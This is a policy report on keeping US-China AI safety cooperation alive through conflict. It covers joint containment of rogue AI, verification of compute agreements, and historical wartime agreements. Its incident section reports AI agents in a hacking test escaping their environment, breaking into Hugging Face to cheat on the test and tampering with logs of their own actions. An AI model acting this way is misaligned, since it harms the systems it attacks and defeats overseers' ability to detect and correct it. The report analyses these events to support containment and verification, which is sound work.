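Allowing grain exports was a bigger concession, because they earned one belligerent money. Russia's navy was blocking Ukraine's ports in 2022 when the UN and Türkiye brokered the Black Sea Grain Initiative. Ukraine would not sign a document with Russia, so each signed separately with the mediators, according to EDAM's *The Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2023). Inspectors from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN searched ships together for unauthorised cargo and crew, and military craft had to keep a set distance from the shipping corridor. Ukraine exported 32.8 million tonnes of food under the deal in a year. Russia got some assurance that the ships were not carrying weapons, and a UN promise to help its own food and fertiliser exports.

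Russia pulled out in October 2022, after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol, and came back four days later, saying that Ukraine had promised in writing not to use the corridor for military purposes. In the summer of 2023 it let the deal expire. No new ships had received approval since 27 June, according to UN Geneva's *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023). President Putin complained that "nothing was done" for Russian exports. He was exaggerating, but Russia's agricultural bank was still cut off from the SWIFT payment system. The UN had offered to help, but only Western governments could have reconnected it.

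### The five steps of joint containment

For two states at war to contain a rogue AI together, one would have to notice it and warn the other. The other would have to believe that it was not facing an enemy attack or a trick. They would then have to share technical signs of the AI, such as internet addresses and stolen passwords, so that each could find it on its own networks and remove it. Throughout, both would need some assurance that the other was not using the interruption to win the war.

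A peacetime incident in July 2026 shows how long some of these steps can take. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. They wanted to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, and the dates come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

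| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

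The companies were in the same country, shared a police force and had no reason to fight, so enemies would probably be slower.

OpenAI noticed its own runaway agents about a week after the attack peaked. By then someone had already notified the FBI, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the models had done in hours what would take a human hacker weeks. A government cannot warn others of an escape that its own companies have missed, so the victim would often notice first. In a war, the victim would have to call the country it suspected of attacking it, over a hotline that country might not answer. A government that did discover its own AI's escape would have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning would reveal that it had lost control of one of its best systems.

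The warning would be even harder to believe. Before anyone knew who was responsible, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that his company had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" joined in. His guess was reasonable but wrong, because no humans had initiated the attack. A government at war would make the same guess, and might have only minutes to decide.

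Proof that an AI carried out an attack would not show whether the attack was an accident. In 2025, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a cyberattack that Anthropic's own model carried out largely without human help (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). The model's country of origin would not show this either. Hugging Face analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses this case to argue against judging models by nationality. Attackers can also use models from other countries, so an attack by a Chinese model could come from anyone.

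In December 1943, after a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari, hundreds of people fell ill with mustard gas burns. An American army doctor needed several days to establish that the gas had come from an American ship sunk in the raid, which had been secretly carrying gas bombs. The Allies did not retaliate for what might have been a German gas attack, but they could check because the ship was theirs. With a rogue AI, the best evidence of whether an attack was deliberate might be in the enemy's data centre. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that talks can help the two countries tell accidents from intended uses of AI weapons, which is a good reason to hold them before a war.

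Sharing technical signs quickly is feasible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and extracted signs of the intruder in hours instead of days. But a detailed alert could also help an enemy attack. If a government therefore left out the weakness that let the agents in, the other side might be unable to fix it in its own systems. The evidence might also be false. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that studied the agents' transcripts, told Forlini that the agents spent a large part of their effort tampering with logs of their own actions. If one government passed on altered logs in good faith, the other could take them for a deliberate deception.

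A state needs the least cooperation from its enemy when it removes the AI from its own computers, because neither side has to let in foreign inspectors. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials, and OpenAI deactivated its prototype, in each case partly to protect itself. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services, one of them as a relay. In a war, some of those services might be in neutral countries, which would have to cooperate too. Governments also need a way to make companies act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A data centre that an army was using would be harder to deal with, because shutting it down could lead to deaths at the front.

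Most of the wartime deals required some assurance that the other side would not exploit them. Britain got sealed wagons, Bashir got a promise about troop build-ups, and Russia was allowed to search ships. Checking that a data centre has paused is much harder than searching a ship's hold. Belligerents have also rarely agreed to stop using a weapon they relied on. The ICRC appealed for limits on bombing civilians in 1940 and again in 1943, without success. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) finds that twentieth-century limits on targeting civilians generally failed, while states mostly kept the treaties on chemical weapons. A general pause in military AI would resemble a bombing ban, so governments would be more likely to accept the shutdown of specific infected machines, much as Russia and Ukraine accept ceasefires around a single power line at Zaporizhzhia.

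### How sure a government should be before it acts

Suppose a government thinks an alarm is true with probability p. If the alarm is true and both countries act, the government avoids a loss of 100, after paying for the interruption. If the alarm is false, the interruption costs it 10. Acting is worthwhile when

100p > 10(1 − p)

which means p must exceed 10/110, or about 9%. The government should therefore act on many alarms that are probably false. Only the ratio matters, so if the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be about 1%.

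This assumes that the enemy joins in. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that containment fails completely if it does not. Suppose also that an enemy that stays out uses the pause to inflict a military loss of L. The condition becomes

p > [10 + (1 − q)L] / 110q

| Chance that the enemy joins (q) | Loss if it exploits the pause (L) | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 9% |
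| 50% | 0 | 18% |
| 25% | 0 | 36% |
| 90% | 40 | 14% |
| 50% | 40 | 55% |
| 50% | 90 | 100% |

In the last row, a government should not act even if it is certain the alarm is true, because it is as likely to lose 100 as to avoid losing 100.

Better knowledge of the enemy's intentions can matter more than better evidence about the AI. With a possible loss of 40, raising the enemy's chance of joining from 50% to 90% cuts the threshold from 55% to 14%. But both governments would be making this calculation, and if each expected the other to stay out, neither would join, even if both preferred to act together. CNAS, which favours talks with Beijing, admits that China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement is cause for vigilance. Chinese officials would have their own complaints.

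Containment measures are less risky for a country if they help even without the enemy's cooperation. If a country could avoid half the damage by shutting down its own infected machines, even when the enemy did nothing, the 18% in the table would fall to about 12%. This is a good reason to prepare measures that each country would want to take whatever the other does.

The model leaves out time. A government can wait for better evidence, as OpenAI in effect did, but if the AI is spreading, waiting would make the loss larger and containment less likely. It is also hard to estimate p. It is not negligible, since CNAS counts four American developers, including OpenAI, that disclosed escapes during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. But a warning from an enemy would still carry less weight than one from neutral engineers.

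### Would a belligerent want to help?

A sceptic would answer that a country at war may be glad to see its enemy harmed. If an escaped AI were wrecking American power grids, some Chinese generals would see no reason to stop it. Suppose the AI would do equal damage to both countries, and a government counts each unit of enemy loss as half a unit of gain to itself. Stopping the AI is then worth 50 to that government instead of 100, and the basic threshold rises from 9% to 17%. If the government counts each unit of enemy loss as a full unit of gain, it has nothing to gain by helping.

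The reply is that copies of a rogue AI would not stay on one side. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) describes how wind could blow gas back over the troops who had released it, and software travels more easily than gas. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, so the July attack hit a service that both countries use. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but if the agents had altered some, people in both countries could have downloaded them within hours.

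The reply is strong but depends on what kind of AI escaped. The July agents ran on models inside OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop them by switching the models off. A model that copied itself elsewhere would need many specialised chips to run, and most data centres with those chips are in the United States and China. Each country would therefore be a likely refuge for the other's runaway system.

A government might also believe it could protect itself alone. China already filters its internet traffic with the rest of the world and might hope to cut the connection in time. Israel agreed to the pauses in Gaza even though it had already begun vaccinating its own soldiers, but it had weeks to change its mind. Enemies would probably be most willing to cooperate once the AI had visibly spread to both countries, when it would also be hardest to contain.

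## Verification that keeps working between hostile states

Enemies that agreed to shut down infected machines would each want proof that the other had done it, and rivals that agreed in peacetime to limit AI training would want similar proof every day. In September 2026 Bessent dismissed an American pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Verification is the usual answer to that objection, since a government has less to fear from a limit if it can see that its rival is keeping to it.

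No state has yet verified another's AI work under an agreement, so the evidence consists of engineering proposals, a few trials, and Iran's attacks on commercial data centres in 2026. The attacks are a close analogy for the physical danger to a monitored site, but we can learn little from them about the politics of verification because nobody was inspecting the data centres.

### What there is to check

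In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that each state declares its large data centres and what it does with them. The other state must then check that the declared work took place as described, that the resulting models obey the agreed rule, that the declared data centres do nothing else, and that no undeclared ones exist. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips running for months, so small companies and home computers would be exempt. A state that wants to cheat will target whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

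Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: functions built into chips, recorders on network links, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks. The team treats satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), sorted ten methods into those a state could use from outside, those that needed the host's permission and those that needed special hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues tested their ideas against deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

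These studies mainly assess how well a method would detect cheating. In a war or a sharp crisis, it also matters whether the method needs the host's continuing consent, people on site or a live data link, and whether anyone would notice at once if it failed.

### Satellites and electricity

Satellite monitoring is the best-developed method. Governments have used satellites to count missiles since the 1960s, and the research group Epoch AI already tracks the largest data centres with commercial images and building permits. A site with 100,000 chips of the type that trained many leading models in 2024 needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Its substations and cooling equipment are hard to hide, and analysts can use its power supply to estimate the largest number of chips it could run.

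Images cannot show what the chips at a site are doing. Baker and colleagues also doubt that images would reveal every site a determined state wanted to hide, though hiding one would cost more and involve more people who might talk.

A satellite can monitor a country without its permission, and the satellite's owner knows immediately if it stops working. In a war between the United States and China it might well stop, since both countries have shown that they can shoot satellites down. China was also never a party to the agreements in which the United States and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

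### Counting chips

Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could in principle track each chip as they tracked each missile under New START. Baker and colleagues suggest picking chips at random and confirming where they are and who owns them, from the factory to the scrapyard. Cameras and hard-to-forge identification marks would help. The main difficulty is the chips that companies have already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

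Companies keep records of the chips they sell, but there is no international register. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach the company's servers. Earlier that year Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspicions that chips it sold in China contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which the company denied. A register based on American software would probably meet the same suspicion, even in peacetime.

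If inspections stopped, the last chip count would still be a reasonable guide for some months, because the host country could add chips only as fast as it could make, buy or smuggle them.

### Recorders and meters inside the data centre

Thousands of chips constantly exchange data while training a large model. A network tap is a device that copies some of this traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with the work the host declared. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing all the traffic through each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the devices would have to record a random sample. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

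Engineers are still designing these devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one that captures the traffic on a cluster's links for later checking, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The design does not cover chips the host has not declared.

Power meters are much simpler, but their readings are hard to interpret. A chip may achieve anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the task and how well engineers have programmed it, so the same amount of electricity can correspond to very different amounts of useful work. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the readings with those expected from the declared work. The margin of error would be wide enough to hide a small violation, though probably not a very large one.

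Rules on the use of AI, such as a ban on certain military applications, would be harder to check than rules on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that monitors can currently tell training from use by the pattern of computation, but that the patterns may become too similar to tell apart.

### Functions built into chips

The newest chips already have some of the necessary functions. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved basic software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data so that each sees only the result. With both, a chip could produce a signed record of which model it trained and on what data, and an outsider could test the model without being able to copy it.

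*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the method is ready for commercial models, but warns that its designers did not intend it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious, citing Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in the relevant security technology of Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers generally cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

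A more drastic proposal is a chip that works properly only if it regularly receives a licence, so that a hidden data centre would soon become useless. But if the rival government issued the licences, it could cripple the host country's computing on the first day of a war. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host issue its own licences on a few chips that the rival monitors. The rival would see each licence but could not refuse it. That removes the danger, but the monitoring lasts only as long as the host allows it.

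### Re-running a sample of the work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Under a sampling scheme, the host would declare its checkpoints, data and code. The other side would then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between each pair, and see whether the result matched the later checkpoint. It has to pick after the declaration, or the host could prepare only the segments it knew would be checked.

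Suppose that 1% of a long run's segments are false and the checkers re-run 300 of them. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.049, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 95%. In general, if a fraction f is false and the checkers test n segments, the chance of catching the host is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one in 300 | Tests needed for 95% |
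|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of tests needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 tests would repeat 3% of the work, and in a run of 100,000 they would repeat 0.3%. Sampling therefore takes little compute, but it can miss a small false share of a very large run. One per cent of a run of 10²⁷ operations is 10²⁵, enough to train a powerful model.

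The 95% figure also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs exposed only half of them, the figure would fall to 78%. Honest segments can fail too, because chips running the same program do not always give identical results. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed the test, 300 tests would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Friendly governments could resolve a false alarm with a second test, but hostile ones might publish the first result. The checkers would therefore need to agree beforehand on how many failures count as evidence of cheating.

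Researchers have tested re-running only in limited experiments. It is hardest to apply when a model learns from data it generates during training, as in much reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Baker and colleagues think further checks on the data might solve this.

The host would not want to hand its models to a rival, so Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. During training, special hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes derived from the data that do not reveal it. The host would later bring the data to the neutral site, where checkers would use the codes to test whether it was the original. This arrangement could tolerate an interruption better than most, since checkers could examine work done during a crisis once it ended. But the host would have to keep the data and not tamper with the hardware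 in the meantime.

### Inspectors and staff

Many of the technical methods are unfinished, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors could count chips, check seals and look for rooms missing from the plans. The IAEA has decades of practice in similar work, and Krawec (2026) examines each of its methods for lessons about AI in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Baker and colleagues note that a host might trust a neutral agency more than its rival's officials, but that an agency would lack a major power's intelligence sources. As a compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries for interviews. That might also help in a war, when no government would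 want the enemy's nationals in its data centres.

People who work in AI could report violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a large secret project would have to keep a group of similar size quiet. Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews quickly, because neither needs new technology. How well these would work is uncertain, because a state could limit a forbidden project to a few people it trusts and watches, and the number it needs will fall as AI does more of the engineering.

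War would make testimony much rarer. An agreement might protect an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret project in peacetime, but in a war the authorities would probably treat the disclosure as treason. Spies and defectors would still provide some information, but it might come late, as it did with the Soviet germ weapons programme.

### What would stop, and who would notice

| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Needs host's continuing consent | Needs people on site | Needs a live data link | Failure shows at once |
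|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | In use | No | No | Only to the owner | Yes if a satellite is lost; no if a site is hidden |
| Chip records | Company records only | Yes | For spot checks | No | No, only at the next count |
| Network recorders | Designs | Yes | To install and check | Optional | Only with a live link |
| Power meters on site | Meters exist; the analysis is unfinished | Yes | To install and check | Optional | Only with a live link |
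| Signed records from chips | Parts on sale, but breakable | Yes | To check for tampering | Optional | Only with a live link |
| Chips licensed by the rival | Proposal | Only to accept the chips | To check for tampering | Regular contact | Yes, the chips slow down or stop |
| Re-running samples | Small experiments | Yes | At a neutral site | No | Yes if the host refuses; no if it forges |
| Inspectors | Routine for nuclear sites, untried for AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
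| Staff testimony | Used in other fields | For interviews; not for secret sources | For interviews | No | No |

Every method that shows what a data centre is computing depends on the host's consent, except chips licensed by the rival, which no major power is likely to accept. A host could end all the others in an afternoon. Excluding inspectors would at least be obvious. A quietly disabled recorder is more worrying, because the other side would go on relying on it.

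Baker and colleagues suggest keeping recorders off the internet so that they cannot send secrets to the rival or receive commands for sabotage. An isolated recorder would keep working if a war cut the cables between the two countries, but nobody outside would know it was working until someone collected its records. With a live link, the rival would notice a failure within seconds but could not tell whether the cause was cheating, a power cut or a severed cable. In 2022, for example, monitoring data stopped arriving from Chornobyl although no one had stolen nuclear material.

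### A month without monitoring

Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of the Nvidia chip that most leading developers used in 2024. If monitoring lapses for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the chips could perform up to

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

that nobody can account for. This is a ceiling, since no chip runs at its theoretical speed all the time. At 35%, a plausible rate for a large training run, the figure would be about 9 × 10²⁵.

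The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. Both laws impose extra duties above these thresholds but do not ban the models. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Amount of computation | Time at full speed | Time at 35% |
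|---|---|---|
| EU threshold (10²⁵) | 28 hours | 3 days |
| California threshold (10²⁶) | 12 days | 33 days |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | 58 days | 165 days |

A month's gap would therefore be long enough to train a model well above the European threshold, and perhaps one above California's, but not to repeat the largest run of 2025 from scratch. The largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger, because the computation behind leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. A month is still a concern because the host could use it to continue training a model it already had, and newer chips are more than twice as fast. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a gap of fixed length becomes more dangerous over time.

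Inspectors cannot fully repair such a gap afterwards. They can weigh the uranium left in a store, but computation leaves no similar material to measure. A new count would show that all 100,000 chips were still in their racks, but not what they had computed during the month. Someone could also have copied the resulting model onto a few drives and removed it. Only records made at the time would help, either from recorders that kept running or from host files whose contents earlier commitments had fixed. Without them, a rival planning for the worst would probably assume that the chips had performed the full 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

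### Data centres as targets

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Amazon reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third in Bahrain from a nearby explosion, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware). The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

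Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to identify how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon would not comment on the claim. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's Claude, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of it. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another strike in Bahrain, using cruise missiles against what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). By September Amazon had concluded that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

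These strikes weaken one argument against verification, that declaring a data centre's location would expose it to attack. No AI agreement covered the buildings, so Iran found them without help from inspectors. Large data centres are visible from space, and their owners often advertise the region they are in. Baker and colleagues add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and shielding could reduce the risk of attack.

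The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Missile silos are concrete shafts built to survive an attack, whereas data centres depend on exposed equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers could take it fully offline. Attacking a nuclear base would also have risked nuclear retaliation, which attacking a commercial data centre might not. Iran had already been at war for a day when it struck Amazon's data centres, so fear of starting a war could not restrain it.

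Detailed monitoring data would be more dangerous than locations. A country may have dozens of large data centres, and only a few may be training the models its army needs. Records of what each site was doing would help an enemy choose which to attack. Live power readings would also show whether a strike had worked and when repairs were complete. Iran accused nuclear inspectors of helping its attackers, and a Chinese or American general could have better reason to say the same about a live feed from a data centre.

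The obvious protection is to send checkers less data. An agreed program could report only whether a site complies, while the underlying records stay sealed at the site or are released after a delay. Baker and colleagues propose such limits mainly to protect commercial and state secrets, but these limits would also make the data less useful for targeting. The other side would learn of a violation or a broken device later, so governments would have to choose between quick warning and safety from attack.

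A strike on a monitored data centre could destroy its sealed records, and with them the only evidence of what it had been doing. Amazon said it had exhausted every way to recover data in Bahrain that customers had not copied elsewhere before the sites went down. A host with something to hide could also erase its records and blame a strike. An encrypted copy in a neutral country would reduce both risks.

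A strike would also make chips harder to count. Outsiders could not easily tell which chips lay under the rubble and which the host had recovered and installed elsewhere. Like Iran with its uranium, the host might have good reason not to disclose this.

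## What the surviving agreements had in common, and how to design for a rupture

Governments that want AI safety cooperation to survive a conflict can learn from arrangements that faced one. Of the 14 arrangements below, eight kept working and six stopped. The entries for cost and gain are judgements.

| Arrangement | Severity of conflict | What happened | Cost of continuing | Both sides gained during it? | People crossed a border? | Third party ran it? | Public visibility |
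|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Cold War crises | Continued | Very low | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Crises, proxy war | Continued | Low | Yes | Once a year | No | Low |
| Missile launch notices | Proxy war | Continued | Very low | Yes | No | No | Low |
| India–Pakistan nuclear lists | Short wars | Continued | Very low | Yes | No | No | Low |
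| Pugwash conferences | Cold War crises | Continued | Low | Yes | Yes | Private committee | Low |
| IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia | Long war | Continued | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Prisoner visits and parcels, Germany and Western Allies | World war | Continued | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| No gas on Europe's battlefields | World war | Continued | Low | Yes | No | No | High |
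| US-China talks, 2022 | Crisis | Suspended, some for two years | Low | Mostly the US | Yes | No | Mixed |
| New START checks | Proxy war | Stopped | Moderate | Doubtful for Russia | Yes | No | High |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Short wars | Survived three, then suspended | High for India | Mostly Pakistan | For inspections | Partly | High |
| IAEA inspections in Iran | Bombing | Mostly stopped | High for Iran | No | Yes | Yes | High |
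| German–Allied scientific meetings | World war and after | Stopped until the late 1920s | Low | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| Black Sea grain deal | Long war | Expired after a year | High for Russia | Mostly Ukraine | Yes | Yes | High |

The clearest pattern is that all eight arrangements that continued helped both sides during the conflict, while five of the six that stopped helped only one side or helped one much more than the other. The exception is scientific exchange, which Allied scientists cut off even though they lost by doing so.

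Low cost was a less reliable sign that an arrangement would survive. Six of the eight low-cost arrangements continued, but governments lost little by cancelling scientific meetings and the US-China talks of 2022, which were also inexpensive to hold. An arrangement seems safer when stopping it would hurt the government that stops it.

All four arrangements that required no travel continued, compared with four of the ten that required it. A third party may help when people have to travel, since three of the six travel-dependent arrangements with a third party continued, but only one of the four without one. Third parties did not guarantee survival, however. The IAEA lost most of its access in Iran, and the UN could not save the grain deal.

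### Reasons to doubt the patterns

The judgements about gain came after the outcomes were known, so that pattern looks stronger than it is. For example, it is easy to decide that Russia gained little from New START inspections once Russia has refused them. Travel and visibility are easier to judge without hindsight.

All five arrangements with low visibility continued, compared with three of the other nine. If visibility made no difference, the chance of all five falling among the eight survivors would be

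8/14 × 7/13 × 6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10 ≈ 3%

That calculation assumes a random sample, but these are cases that historians and journalists found worth describing. Quiet agreements that failed probably left less of a record. Three of the five quiet agreements that survived were also between Washington and Moscow, whose forces never fought a war against each other. The hotline, the launch notices and the nuclear lists are all cheap and quiet and require no travel, so the table cannot show which of these features mattered most.

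Most of the wars were limited in length or in who fought. Only the world wars set great powers against each other at full strength. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, but their governments had no agreements with each other for that war to test. The two arrangements that survived a world war, on gas and on prisoners, both let each side retaliate if the other broke the rules. An AI incident channel would give governments some of this leverage, because one that stopped sending warnings could expect to stop receiving them. A promise to limit compute would give them less, because a state that cheated might gain a lead before its rival could respond.

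### Separate the technical channel from the summit

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts by Washington and Moscow to agree on notices of missile launches. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of long-range launches that went beyond a country's own territory, but this requirement never took effect because the US Senate did not ratify the treaty. In May 1988 negotiators moved launch notices out of the talks on the much larger START treaty, and the two countries signed a separate agreement on them about two weeks later. That agreement has six short articles, and no disruptions to it have been reported. A broader scheme signed in 2000 failed, partly because Russia would not carry it out while the United States pursued missile defence with NATO.

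Timing explains some of this, since relations were improving in 1988 and collapsing in 1979. But the separate agreement has outlasted both START, which lapsed in 2009, and New START, which expired in 2026. The AI incident channel of September 2026 appears in two lists of summit outcomes. It would have a better chance of outlasting the relationship between the two presidents if it had a short agreement of its own, with named agencies to run it.

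Keeping a technical channel separate from politics is not enough to protect it. Alberque and colleagues suggest that the Incidents at Sea Agreement may have survived because the US and Soviet navies negotiated and ran it, which kept it relatively free of politics. But the US and Chinese militaries also ran their own maritime consultations, and Beijing cancelled them in 2022. China's leaders can order any agency to stop talking, so a technical channel with China is safe only while they want it.

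An older Chinese example is more encouraging. Freeman and McFarland point to regular talks between the United States and China that began in the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other and President Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. The talks continued quietly until Henry Kissinger visited China in 1971. They may often have been "structured shouting matches", but they are credited with reducing the risk of conflict at several points.

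Freeman and McFarland also want a nonpartisan coordinator, attached to the US National Security Council, who would stay on when the presidency changed hands. This would address the kind of neglect that ended the Geneva AI talks. The coordinator would help less in a war, when a president could ignore them, and could not prevent turnover in Beijing.

Xiao Qian's proposal for cooperation without trust is a good guide to what the technical channel should cover. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) explains that Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust. She argues that AI weakens the Chinese view, because AI risks spread across borders whether or not governments trust each other. She would start with less politically sensitive subjects, such as reports of system failures,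 basic safety principles for high-risk uses, and crisis communication.

In her later article, Xiao is less confident that trust can be left out. She wrote in September that official progress would probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and asked governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. That is sensible advice for diplomats, but a channel that depends on it would be among the first to fail in a Taiwan crisis, when sanctions would be likely.

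### Fix the dates and keep each duty small

A fixed meeting date puts the burden on whoever wants to cancel. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the Incidents at Sea Agreement eight times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing it. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked officials out of it, and the Americans went to Moscow. Cifrino argued that Moscow might call a delay a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the incidents.

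If the review had needed a fresh invitation every year, it could have lapsed without anyone cancelling it. The AI Dialogue still depends on such invitations. An AI agreement could instead require each side to send a message on the first day of every month, either reporting incidents or stating that there were none. Officials would need no new permission to send it, and the other side would notice a missing message at once. But a monthly "nothing to report" could become routine and hide real incidents, much as India and Pakistan can exchange nuclear lists without either knowing whether the other's is complete.

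Each duty should also be small. The 1988 agreement requires one message at least 24 hours before a launch, giving the planned date and the launch and impact areas. In June 2000 Washington and Moscow signed a much more ambitious plan for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians, supported by 62 more Russians, would share missile launch warnings around the clock. The center never opened because, according to Alberque and colleagues, the two governments could not settle disputes over funding, liability, taxes and missile defence, and gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

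The centre failed in years when the two countries were on fairly good terms, so hostility was not the only obstacle. A jointly staffed AI testing centre would probably face the same arguments over who pays, who is liable and what the foreign staff may see. Xiao would begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and let them grow into something more formal. That order seems right because a contact point is useful from its first day and does not need a building.

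### Let a neutral body hold the records

Records are most valuable after a rupture, when each side wants to know what the other did while unmonitored. Neither side has much reason to believe records that only the other has kept. A neutral body could hold sealed copies of incident reports, the list of contact points, and short codes that would reveal any later change to training records. It would not need to read most of this material, which would reduce the risk Iran complained about, that inspection data might help an attacker.

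Governments have proposed much larger institutions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's support for an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Xiao, some American officials and analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, Washington's AI supply-chain initiative. Neither would be neutral in a war between the two countries. The Trump administration's hostility to global governance makes a UN agency with inspectors unlikely for now, but a small records office in a neutral country would require much less of Washington.

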